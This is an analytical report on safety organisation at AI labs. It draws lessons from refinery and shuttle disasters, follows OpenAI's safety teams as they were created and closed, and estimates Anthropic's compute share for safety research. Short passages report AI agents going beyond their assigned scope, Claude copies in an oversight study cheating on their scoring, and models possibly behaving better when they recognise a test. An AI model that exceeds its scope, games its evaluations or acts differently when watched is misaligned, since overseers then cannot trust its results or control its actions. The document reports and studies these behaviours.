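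Later experiments tested how near-misses affect people's own choices. Dillon and Tinsley gave all participants the same failure data, and gave one group an extra paragraph about earlier near-misses. That group was more likely to choose the riskier option. Its members felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that people sense risk through quick association but estimate probability by following rules, so one can change without the other.

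An invented example shows how little one good result should change a manager's mind. Suppose the manager thinks a shortcut has either a 10% or a 30% chance of causing a failure, and finds both equally likely, so the average risk is 20%. After the shortcut works once, the probability that the 10% figure is right rises from 50% to 56%, and the average risk falls to just under 19%. If the manager also learns that the project survived only by luck, the estimate should fall by less, and may even rise.

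The participants made choices on a screen, with no crew or budget at stake. Real managers might be more careful, but they also have deadlines and a reason to see their own past decisions as good. The record at Texas City suggests the effect is at least as strong in practice.

AI labs have already had incidents that could either teach them something or falsely reassure them. When OpenAI's agents went beyond their assigned scope in the Hugging Face incident, the harm fell far short of a catastrophe. If it stayed small only because the agents happened to be pursuing a fairly harmless goal, the incident was a near-miss, but a manager could still take it as evidence that the safeguards were good enough. To tell the difference, investigators have to ask what would have happened with a more capable model or a worse goal, and the good outcome makes that question feel less urgent.

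### How long a company stays careful

A serious accident gets attention that a near-miss does not. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, found that serious errors push a company towards safety and at the same time pull it away from other aims, such as innovation. Their evidence came from 146 drug companies between 1997 and 2004. After a serious error with a drug, a company ran more extensive clinical trials and published more articles about the results, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don’t some organizations learn?*

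The effect then wears off. Journalists and the public move on, and launching new products or cutting costs begins to look more urgent. The company's early success in avoiding another error also makes its managers feel secure, which is a form of learning myopia. Haunschild and colleagues describe a cycle in which the company eventually becomes careless, has another serious error and starts learning again.

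The study covers only eight years, so the swings it detects must take years rather than decades. It does not establish one rate of forgetting for every firm, and other industries differ widely. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, and NASA lost the shuttle Columbia for partly similar reasons 17 years later. BP had several serious incidents at its refinery in Grangemouth, Scotland, in 2000, five years before Texas City. After Grangemouth, investigators from the British regulator told BP that injury rates were not a reliable measure of the risk of a major accident, but BP still relied on them at Texas City.

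The Baker Panel expected BP's attention to its advice to fade. Its opening statement warned that "People can forget to be afraid." The panel told BP not to let safety slip when profits fell or managers changed, and it asked the board to appoint an independent monitor who would report every year for at least five years. It also recommended that BP track signs of the condition of its safeguards, such as overdue inspections, along with past failures.

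Turning a lesson from an accident into a rule can preserve it even when people are no longer afraid or have never heard of the accident. After the Texas City explosion, the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, issued a standard that bans lightweight wooden trailers from hazardous areas, according to a later summary by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. Rules like this are easiest to write when investigators know exactly what killed people, and they mostly prevent a repeat of the same accident.

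### An authority without a launch date

Foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank about a minute after launch in January 2003 and struck the left wing. As the shuttle returned to Earth, hot air entered the damaged wing and destroyed the shuttle, killing all seven astronauts. Foam had hit shuttles on earlier flights without disaster, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. Dillon and Tinsley later studied this mistake.

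After the Challenger disaster, a presidential commission criticised NASA's "silent safety" system, in which budget cuts had left the safety programme short of staff, independence and authority. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected to find a vigorous safety organisation, but found one struggling to preserve what remained of an earlier, stronger programme. Graham Warwick reported for FlightGlobal that the board had no confidence that "renewed post-accident vigilance" alone would keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years. The board therefore proposed changing who made the decisions.

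The board recommended an independent technical authority, a body of engineers that would set the shuttle's technical standards and have sole power to grant exceptions to them. According to the text of the recommendation on Spaceflight Now, the authority would also run the hazard reporting system, decide which events counted as anomalies, and independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the launch schedule or the programme's costs. Board member Stephen Turcotte explained that the programme "should not be deciding its own margins."

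Each of these powers guards against a way a safety team can lose influence without being abolished. If managers can call foam damage routine, the engineers never get to discuss it as a danger. If managers can also grant exceptions, they will waive even a strict standard whenever it threatens a launch date. Texas City had the same weakness. BP restarted the tower even though staff had reported faults in its level gauge and a pressure valve, and it skipped the pre-restart safety review that its own policy required.

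NASA began by creating the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which tested and reviewed problems independently. The centre gave NASA a second opinion from engineers across the country, but it had no veto. The agency later gave the technical authority to its chief engineer. In June 2006 he and the chief safety officer declined to approve the launch of the shuttle Discovery because they thought its tank might still shed dangerous pieces of foam. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. The flight ended safely, but that is little evidence about whether the decision was right.

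A critical assessment published by SpaceRef argued that NASA's early commitment to a launch date had driven many important decisions about how it carried out the board's advice. It also criticised the agency for adopting the recommendations without first studying them in detail, since the board had not considered them in the context of the whole shuttle programme. An organisation under public pressure can therefore follow its investigators' recommendations too literally, as well as not closely enough.

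### A research budget and a veto

A technical authority and the separate research unit of ambidexterity theory both have their own staff and budget and report to the top of the organisation, but they are kept separate for different reasons. The research unit exists to create something new, and managers might otherwise take its people and money for current products. A technical authority is separate so that the launch schedule doesn't affect its judgment when it has to stop the organisation from doing something dangerous.

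Separate units and technical authorities also fail in different ways. Most unsuccessful separate units in O'Reilly and Tushman's study were cut off from the main business's resources. A technical authority suffers if it lacks information, which is why the Columbia board wanted it to run the hazard reports itself, but it is also at risk when it gets too close to the programme it checks. Although support from senior managers helped the research units succeed, in the Discovery launch the most senior manager set aside the engineers' objection.

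OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, which matches one power on the board's list, the check on launch readiness. The other powers would apply much earlier, when a lab decides which test results count as warnings and when a team may skip a test. Anthropic dropped its promise to keep risk acceptably low whatever its rivals did, which is a useful test of Turcotte's rule. Anthropic may have had good reasons, but it relaxed a margin it had set itself while racing those rivals.

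An authority that never suffers from a delay can be too cautious. At a lab, each refusal would reduce sales and might help a less careful competitor. Product managers who expect a refusal may also stop reporting problems. The board's answer was to give the authority control of the reporting system, but staff can still decide what to write down. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues from past disasters that a good safety culture makes it more acceptable for staff to raise a risk or refuse to continue, but that the effect on the system depends on authority and incentives.

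The value of a veto also depends on the standards behind it. NASA's engineers could examine the tank, measure the foam and estimate the damage from a strike. At an AI lab, even a fully independent authority would not know what to require of a system far more capable than today's until it had the results of long-horizon research. A lab therefore needs both a research unit to work out what counts as safe and an authority to insist on it.

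### Where the comparison breaks down

Researchers have recently drawn many lessons for AI labs from hazardous industries. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews this work and describes nuclear safety regulation as a fairly new theme in it. The review finds that researchers now study accident reporting in nuclear power and aviation as a model for AI. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) treats nuclear energy as the closest parallel among the industries it examines, but acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem less clear.

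*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors check whether a lab actively looks for hidden weaknesses before they cause incidents. The idea comes from industries where engineers believe that attention to procedures and near-misses can prevent many catastrophes. That belief is reasonable for a refinery, where small and large accidents involve the same physics. A small leak releases the same flammable vapour that causes an explosion in larger amounts, so 607 leaks in a year are a clear warning.

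Nobody knows whether small failures in AI systems are related to large ones in this way. Some of the Claude copies in Anthropic's oversight study cheated on their scoring. That could be an early form of the behaviour that would make a much more capable system dangerous, or a fault that better training will remove. No catastrophic loss of control has happened, so researchers cannot check which minor failures come before one. Cheating is a more relevant measure for a lab to track than user complaints, but it may still not predict a catastrophe.

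BP had the relevant knowledge before the Texas City explosion. The refinery had recorded 23 deaths in the previous 30 years, and in 1992 the federal workplace safety regulator, OSHA, cited a similar vent stack there as unsafe, then withdrew the citation in a settlement. Engineers also knew the solution. The disaster shows that knowledge alone does not prevent accidents, and an AI lab has to overcome the same pressures while knowing much less.

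Safety cases are a partial substitute for accident records. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain formally introduced the method for nuclear power in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) adapts it to frontier AI and says that, in some uses, frontier AI meets the basic definition of a safety-critical system. The method at least makes developers write down why they think a system is safe, so that others can find the weak steps. But staff can treat such documents as a formality. At Texas City, for example, someone had ticked a box saying that overfilling the tower was not a credible danger.

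Older industries also have regulators, though this is a smaller advantage than it seems. OSHA concentrated its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates, so, like BP, it missed the danger at Texas City. After the explosion it found 301 violations of its most serious kind and fined BP $21 million. That fine, its largest up to that time, was about 2% of the refinery's profit for the previous year. A regulator of AI labs could make the same mistake if it judged them mainly by complaints about their current products.

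AI developers can deliberately provoke a model into failing in a closed environment and repeat the test thousands of times, whereas engineers cannot repeatedly cause refinery accidents to see what goes wrong. These tests can supply some of the experience that other industries have gained from accidents. They work best for failures that researchers have thought of, and a capable model, unlike refinery equipment, might recognise a test and behave better during it.

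## The organisational record: safety teams created, moved and closed

Since 2023 the leading AI labs have set up research units to study future dangers, and other teams to judge whether a new model is too dangerous to release. OpenAI has the longest public record of both, partly because it announced its teams prominently and partly because former members spoke to reporters. None of its teams studying future dangers has kept its original form for four years.

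### The Superalignment pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI gave a new team, Superalignment, four years to solve the problem of controlling superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) explained that methods such as human feedback would not work for superintelligence, because people cannot reliably supervise a system much smarter than they are.

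The team planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one, then use vast amounts of compute to have it work on the rest of the problem. This required a way to train a model on tasks that people cannot check. To test the result, the team would search automatically for bad behaviour and for suspicious computations inside the model. It would also train some models to be misaligned deliberately, to see whether its methods caught them.

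OpenAI presented the Superalignment team as an addition to its work on current models like ChatGPT. OpenAI's head of trust and safety left that summer, and the company gave up looking for a successor, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). That December it divided its safety work further, in an unusually clear split by time horizon. Safety Systems took charge of deploying models safely, Preparedness assessed new models for danger, and Superalignment remained responsible for systems that did not exist yet.

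OpenAI also promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Later accounts often shortened this to 20% of OpenAI's compute, which is a much bigger promise. The pledge covered only a share of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would become a smaller share of the company's total compute as it bought more chips. OpenAI promised the compute for work on the problem and expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted compute that Superalignment never used.

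The team did not know how to interpret the pledge. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites one person familiar with the team's work, who said it might mean 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first with most of the compute in the final year. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and its supply doubled annually, to 800 units in the fourth. Under the most generous reading, the team would get 20 units every year, and its share of the total would fall from 20% in the first year to 2.5% in the fourth. At 5 units a year, its share in the fourth year would be about 0.6%.

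### Refused requests and two resignations

About half a dozen people familiar with OpenAI's Superalignment team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budgets. Executives routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions.

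These sources were anonymous, they gave no figure for what the team did receive, and some probably had reason to resent its closure. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. The account is still credible because several people agreed on it and Leike complained publicly about the same shortage. It does not prove that OpenAI broke its promise, since the pledge had no yearly schedule and the company could leave most of the compute until the end. The lack of a schedule was a serious flaw because a team can't plan large experiments around compute that may arrive in three years, or hold the company to an undefined allocation.

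The team had also lost Sutskever, its only member with enough influence to win compute for it. OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, with Sutskever voting in favour. After staff rebelled and Altman returned, Sutskever left the board and never went back to work at the company. Five people said the team's compute shortage then grew worse, and another said the shortage had existed from the start.

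In O'Reilly and Tushman's terms, Superalignment was a separate unit that lost its support at the top. Separate units without that support failed in all four cases they studied. If the shortage began before the team lost its sponsor, even a co-founder's support was not enough. A new sponsor could have helped the team regain influence, but only a budget that executives could not revise every quarter would have fixed a shortage that existed from the start.

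In May 2024 both leaders, Sutskever and Leike, left within days of each other. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities for some time and had reached a breaking point. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI.

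Sutskever's friendlier farewell is weak evidence that he had no concerns about the company. At the time, OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements under which it could take back their vested shares if they criticised it. Altman said he had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never enforced it and was changing its paperwork.

OpenAI closed Superalignment after Leike resigned, less than eleven months into its four-year plan, and moved the remaining staff of about 25 to other teams. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike that safety needed "a very tight feedback loop" and harmony between safety and capabilities. They put more weight on testing models under development than on theories about controlling future ones. That position is defensible, but it set aside much of the team's purpose, which was to prepare methods before the models that needed them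 existed.

This line of research continued after the team closed. The team's December 2023 paper used a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* used the same basic arrangement in 2026. OpenAI also returned to the idea of an automated researcher, which Pachocki now ranks among its most urgent priorities. By October 2024, the two people who had led the work at OpenAI had left, Leike to join Anthropic and Sutskever to start his own company, according to Fortune (2024).

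### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team studied whether the company and the rest of the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Rosie Campbell, a former member, testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the team worried particularly about a few companies controlling a disproportionate share of AI capability, Piedmont Exedra reported. Better alignment does not solve this long-horizon problem, because a company could build a perfectly obedient system and still gain too much power.

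OpenAI closed the team in October 2024, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned after more than six years at the company. He said that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He wanted to work on policy for the whole industry and to publish more freely than OpenAI allowed. The economics researchers moved to work under the new chief economist, and the other staff joined other teams. The Mission Alignment team was due to take over some projects.

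Brundage's team was a separate unit, but its influence came from giving advice. He described his audience as OpenAI's executives and board, and said he had already told them much of what he thought the company needed to do. Such a team needs little compute, so its closure was a smaller material loss than Superalignment's. It was also more vulnerable to one person leaving, because its access to the company's leaders depended heavily on Brundage.

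Altman announced the Mission Alignment team, led by Joshua Achiam, on 25 September 2024. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had closed the team "in recent weeks" and moved its seven employees elsewhere. Other outlets reported the closure on 11 and 12 February 2026, so it happened in January or early February, about 16 months after the team began. Achiam became chief futurist, then left OpenAI by August.

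Reporters disagreed about what the team was for. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, described its work as making AI systems safe, trustworthy and consistent with human values. Ftrain quotes another version of the article's opening, in which the team's job was to communicate OpenAI's mission to the public and its own employees. Platformer described the team as promoting the mission that AGI should benefit everyone, which is closer to the second version. If that is right, closing Mission Alignment ended little technical research, although the team's name makes it look like Superalignment's successor. The closure may still have reduced attention to the mission, in Ocasio's sense, because a team that keeps raising a company's founding purpose can put that purpose on the agenda of meetings about other things.

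### Preparedness and the merger of 2026

OpenAI's Preparedness team tested models for abilities that could cause a catastrophe, such as help with biological weapons, and designed ways to contain them. The computer scientist Aleksander Mądry set it up in 2023. OpenAI moved him to another research role in 2024, Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead the team.

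That July, OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations. Saachi Jain replaced Johannes Heidecke, the departing head of safety systems, initially as interim head. She reports to Mia Glaese, whose job grew from running alignment research to vice president of research and safety. Chief research officer Mark Chen told staff that safety needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* gives the same reporting lines.

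Chen's memo, obtained by Wired, also said that OpenAI was training models at a much faster pace and that release cycles had become much shorter. This is a good reason to involve safety staff early, since a team that first sees a model a week before launch can do little about it. But it could also hurt long-horizon work, because Chen's plan put safety staff closer to the pressure to produce. Repenning and Sterman found that people under growing pressure of this kind take time from the work that is slowest to show results.

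In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, and its spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) accepted the denial and said that, as far as it knew, the only change was that Scandinaro no longer led the team. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) also printed the denial but noted that it did not contradict the reported arrangement, in which senior people divided the work by subject.

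The dispute is mostly about what counts as a team. In both accounts, each kind of danger has its own leader under Jain, with no head of Preparedness in between. That leaves nobody whose whole job is to look at catastrophic risks together, which matters when one danger adds to another, as when a model that can improve itself also becomes better at hacking. Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI in a narrower job, studying the implications of AI that improves itself, so the company kept his knowledge.

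Preparedness was not fully independent even before the merger, because Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was already responsible for its evaluations. The bigger change is that one vice president, Glaese, is now responsible both for making models more capable and for judging how dangerous they are. The Columbia board wanted NASA's technical authority to have no responsibility for the launch schedule or the programme's costs, and Glaese's job does not meet that standard.

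Good people in a badly designed position can still hold up a launch, as someone at OpenAI did soon afterwards. In August the company slowed its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "critical" level for cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. OpenAI has not disclosed who made the decision. The company was also rewriting the framework that defined that level, while the people who apply it were changing.

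### Anthropic as a spin-out that kept the safety staff

Seven people, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Former employees told Nolan (*Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026) that the group left mainly because it thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with a technology as powerful as AI. Some said personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei also played a part.

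Christensen recommended spin-outs because they let a small group serve customers that the parent company ignores. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to pursue a purpose rather than a group of customers, and they had a safety team before they had a product. Quantum owned most of its spin-out, Plus Development, and could bring its managers back when it needed them. OpenAI had no such control over Anthropic, so Anthropic could influence it only from outside, by hiring its staff and competing with it. Anthropic describes this influence as a "race to the top", in which labs compete on safety.

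The departures also removed people who disagreed with OpenAI's leaders, and by March's reasoning an organisation has most to learn from such people. Leaving let Anthropic's founders build a company around their beliefs, but a company whose members agree can still make mistakes. Anthropic now faces many of the pressures its founders left behind. It sells to businesses, has more than 5,000 employees and listed on the stock market in November 2026. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

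Anthropic divides its safety work by function. Alignment researchers study how to supervise models and whether the models deceive or sabotage. Another group works on interpretability. The Safeguards team deals with misuse of the models Anthropic sells by building filters and enforcing the usage policy, so most of its work is product safety. The Frontier Red Team tests what the newest models can do in areas such as hacking and biology. It was in the policy division under co-founder Jack Clark, outside the group that trains the models, and in March 2026 it joined the Anthropic Institute, a new unit under Clark.

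These groups are separate teams with regular links to the products. Alignment and interpretability researchers examine new Claude models before release, and the alignment team was able to test its best oversight method on a commercial model. The test showed no significant improvement, which the team could not have learned without access to the production system. This arrangement resembles the separate but supported units that did well in O'Reilly and Tushman's study. The red team is also outside the group that trains the models, similar to a technical authority, although the power to test a model is different from the power to block it.

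The same links expose the researchers to the release schedule. A scientist who has to assess each new Claude has less time for problems that will matter in three years, and only the assessments have deadlines. Anthropic's structure suits long-term safety research better than OpenAI's, but many of its advantages depend on founders who want safety work to succeed. As with OpenAI's Superalignment team, those advantages could weaken quickly if the founders lost influence or changed their minds.

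### Google DeepMind and three other labs

Google formed Google DeepMind in April 2023 by merging its two main AI research groups. By August 2024 the lab had an AGI Safety and Alignment team, with one branch researching problems such as scalable oversight and interpretability and the other testing models for dangerous abilities. The team was part of Anca Dragan's larger safety organisation, which also handled safety training for Gemini, the company's commercial models. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was the team's executive sponsor.

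This arrangement meets two of the conditions that helped separate units in other industries: a sponsor near the top and a close link to the main business. Because Dragan oversaw both Gemini's safety and the long-horizon research, she could move a useful method from one to the other. She also had to choose between the two areas when Gemini had an urgent problem, and urgent problems usually take priority. Google DeepMind's reorganisations have drawn much less press coverage than OpenAI's. Its teams may be more stable, or fewer people may leave and speak to reporters.

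Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to the group that built its generative AI products. The team had worked mainly on problems such as bias in Meta's existing systems, so the move changed how Meta organised product safety. It may have been the right decision, because filters and fairness tests need the cooperation of the engineers who ship the product, and customers who notice failures can complain.

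Musk's stated safety strategy for xAI depends more on who owns the company than on its safety teams. He testified that the people building AGI should be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns", according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). By then his rocket company, SpaceX, had acquired xAI and was planning to sell shares to the public, which would expose xAI to the financial pressure he had warned about.

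Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. Unlike most labs, it planned to have only one product, safe superintelligence, which it said would shield its work from short-term commercial pressure. Its researchers don't compete with a product team for compute, but the company also lacks the revenue that pays for compute at OpenAI and Anthropic, and it can't learn from customers. Its investors will presumably want a return eventually. The company also treats capability and safety as a single project, so it avoids the conflict between safety work and current products but still faces the one between safety and capability.

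### The teams side by side

| Team | Dates | Mandate | Leadership or reporting line | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | Control AI much smarter than people | Chief scientist Sutskever, with Leike | Closed; about 25 staff moved |
| OpenAI AGI Readiness | Closed October 2024 | Judge whether OpenAI and the world are ready for AGI | Brundage, who advised executives and the board | Closed when he resigned; staff dispersed |
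| OpenAI Mission Alignment | September 2024 to early 2026 | Promote OpenAI's mission | Achiam | Closed; seven staff moved |
| OpenAI Preparedness | From 2023 | Assess and contain catastrophic risks | Subject leaders under Jain, in research | Lost its own head in July 2026; OpenAI denies closing it |
| OpenAI Safety Systems | From 2023 | Safeguards and evaluations | Jain, under Glaese | Merged into the research organisation, July 2026 |
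| Anthropic alignment and interpretability | Early years onwards | Study how to supervise and understand models | Research teams | Continue |
| Anthropic Safeguards | Active in 2026 | Prevent misuse of current models | Works with product teams | Continues |
| Anthropic Frontier Red Team | Active in 2026 | Test new models for dangerous abilities | Clark, outside model training | Moved to the Anthropic Institute, March 2026 |
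| Google DeepMind AGI Safety and Alignment | In this form by August 2024 | Alignment research and dangerous-ability tests | Dragan, with Legg as sponsor | Continues |
| Meta Responsible AI | Closed November 2023 | Reduce harm from Meta's AI systems | Central team | Split up, mostly into generative AI |

### The case against closing teams

Critics see each closure as the loss of people whose job was to work on distant dangers when nobody else had time. After Superalignment closed, Salib (2024) argued in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* that OpenAI was the best place in the world for someone worried about AI risk to work, because it had the leading models and the resources to study them. He reasoned that sincerely worried researchers would therefore leave only if the company had clearly abandoned its commitment to safety.

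Salib considered whether the work had become obsolete and its leaders were protecting their jobs. He rejected this explanation because Leike and Sutskever could easily have found prestigious work on capabilities instead. His argument is persuasive because Leike had helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and Sutskever had co-created one of OpenAI's early language models.

His stronger conclusion, that OpenAI had stopped taking the danger seriously, doesn't follow. Leike went to a competitor that also trained leading models, and Sutskever founded a new lab. Both could have left because they expected to do better work elsewhere, even if OpenAI still valued safety to some degree. Sutskever had also voted to fire the chief executive he would have had to work for. The resignations are good evidence that two well-informed people preferred the alternatives, as are Leike's reasons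 for why he did.

TNW also reported the more general objection that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay or block a product. This objection applies better to Preparedness than to Superalignment, which did research and did not decide on launches.

### The labs' case for spreading specialists

The labs argue that specialists have more influence when they work beside the people building models. Brockman defended OpenAI's changes in August 2026 as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* reports that Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified in 2026 that other teams were doing some of the research that had belonged to Superalignment and AGI Readiness.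 He listed separate teams for safety systems, preparedness, alignment and the written rules for model behaviour, so OpenAI has kept some specialised units.

This view has a serious argument behind it. TNW points out that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings that nobody acts on, and that its members may know the models less well than the engineers do. Management evidence, including Jansen's survey and the history of Polaroid's digital engineers, also indicates that isolation is harmful.

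However, that evidence supports connecting a separate unit to the rest of the company, not dissolving it. In O'Reilly and Tushman's sample, supported separate units did far better than projects inside existing departments, except where the new product directly replaced an old one. By that standard, OpenAI has a good case for embedding the people who make the next model follow instructions, since their work goes straight into that model.

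Research for systems several generations away has no immediate user inside the company, and a researcher in a product group will usually get more credit for fixing this month's model. Superalignment had a separate goal but lacked sufficient resources and, later, support from senior leadership. It was already failing for those reasons when OpenAI closed it. Restoring its compute and finding it a new sponsor would have addressed those problems more directly than closing it.

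Teams that judge whether a model is safe to release need the kind of independence that the Columbia board recommended. Preparedness would learn more by moving closer to the engineers, and OpenAI could allow that while keeping the final judgment outside the research organisation. The Safety and Security Committee sits outside it and can stop a release. But the committee depends on information from the staff below it, and since July those staff have worked under an executive who is also responsible for research.

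OpenAI set up separate safety units in 2023 and 2024, then moved their members into the wider company, where they may spread what they know. Its defenders could compare this to Hewlett-Packard's alternation between structures, which worked partly because employees kept their contacts and habits after each reorganisation. But the leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Safety Systems teams have all left the company, taking the benefits of the earlier structure with them, and staff told the Financial Times that repeated reshuffles had frustrated them. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) also cited a Wired report that the alignment teams for OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a "messy reorganization".

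### What a list of teams leaves out

In early 2024, Superalignment would have looked like the strongest long-horizon team in the industry on any list of safety teams, because it had a famous leader, a clear goal and a public promise of compute. Such a list would not have shown that the team's requests for compute had been refused, or that Sutskever had stopped coming to work.

Staff numbers can fall without any team closing. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), a former OpenAI researcher said the number of people working on AGI safety had dropped from about 30 to about 16 as individuals left. A lab might also close a small team and put more people on the same problem elsewhere. Kolter said other teams were doing "some" of the old research, which could mean nearly all of it or only a few surviving projects.

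Team names are also a poor guide to the work. Mission Alignment sounded technical but seems to have been mainly about the company's purpose. Safety Systems sounded like ordinary product safety, but its work included evaluations of catastrophic risk. TNW once counted Preparedness as the third safety structure that OpenAI had taken apart, after Superalignment and AGI Readiness. Including Mission Alignment would bring the total to four, and accepting OpenAI's denial would bring it back to three.

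OpenAI's record partly reflects its willingness in 2023 to name a distant problem, put its chief scientist in charge of it and promise resources that outsiders could ask about later. A lab that never announces a long-horizon team has none to close, so counting closures alone would rank OpenAI below a company that had never tried, and would give other labs a reason to announce less.

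## Counting resources: compute, staff and publications

Reporters learned from people who knew OpenAI's Superalignment team that the company had refused the team's requests for compute. Published figures would be more dependable, but labs have released few. The most specific one comes from Anthropic and covers a single week.

### Anthropic's 6%

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to coordinate a slower pace of work. Days later Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI, how well the company oversees AI agents, and how it allocates compute. Anthropic chose compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical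 metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

Safety research took about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. That total excludes compute used to answer customers' requests.

Anthropic used best-effort labels to decide which jobs counted as safety, as Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. It excluded work that improved both safety and capability, as well as compute for safety classifiers, the filters that look for misuse. The first exclusion could make a large difference. If a tenth of the 94% of compute not counted as safety had gone to mixed work, including that work would have raised the safety share from 6% to about 15%.

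The narrow definition is fairly well suited to judging whether safety research is neglected. Labs already have a commercial reason to fund research that also improves their products, so the 6% is closer to a measure of the work that only safety would justify. But it can also include research on protecting today's users, so it does not isolate long-horizon safety.

Anthropic argues that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so safety's share of compute understates its share of the company's effort. This is true of much of the work, since many experiments on deception or supervision use small models and need little compute, as the company's automated oversight study did. But researchers also fit their plans to the compute they expect to get, and with more compute Anthropic could have tried more of that study's ideas on a production model.

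IT之家 also reports that safety makes up about 12% of AI-based research and development, the work that AI itself carries out. Safety research seems to rely more than other research on Claude working as a researcher and less on big training runs. If so, safety's share of compute could rise as Claude takes over more of the work, even if no manager gives safety a higher priority.

### Why one week may mislead

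A lab's research compute rises and falls with its training runs. A lab might use 6 units of compute a week on safety research, 44 on other research, and another 50 while it trains a large new model. Safety's share would be 6% during the training run and 12% after it, although the safety researchers did the same work throughout. The share could also jump just before a release, when staff run many tests on the new model.

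A lab that publishes figures for only one week can choose a week that makes it look good. Anthropic probably didn't, since 6% is not an impressive figure. The risk is greater with the next lab to publish, because it will know what number it has to beat.

Anthropic treats its measurements as prototypes and acknowledges that comparisons between labs would need common methods and independent checks. It plans to give outside evaluators access similar to that of its own risk staff so they can monitor these figures. Regular reports would show whether the July week was typical, and a year of them would be far more useful than a more precise estimate for that week.

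### From research compute to total compute

Anthropic's October 2026 share filing contains audited accounts but no figure for safety. The company describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and assesses it as a whole rather than by workload. Gan calculated from the financial statements that compute for paying customers was at most 38% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. The rest, at least 62% and then at least 73%, included research, model development, the company's own use of Claude and free users.

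If the whole 73% were research and development, safety research would take 0.06 × 0.73, or about 4.4%, of total compute. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, so 4.4% would be roughly $240 million.

Safety research's true share could be below 4.4%, because free users and internal office work take some of the 73%. It could also be somewhat higher, because 73% is a minimum and paying customers may have used less compute than the limit allows. It can't exceed 6%, the share if research took all the compute. The two figures also come from different periods, and one is in dollars while the other is in compute. A reasonable estimate is 3% to 5%, plus the compute for classifiers.

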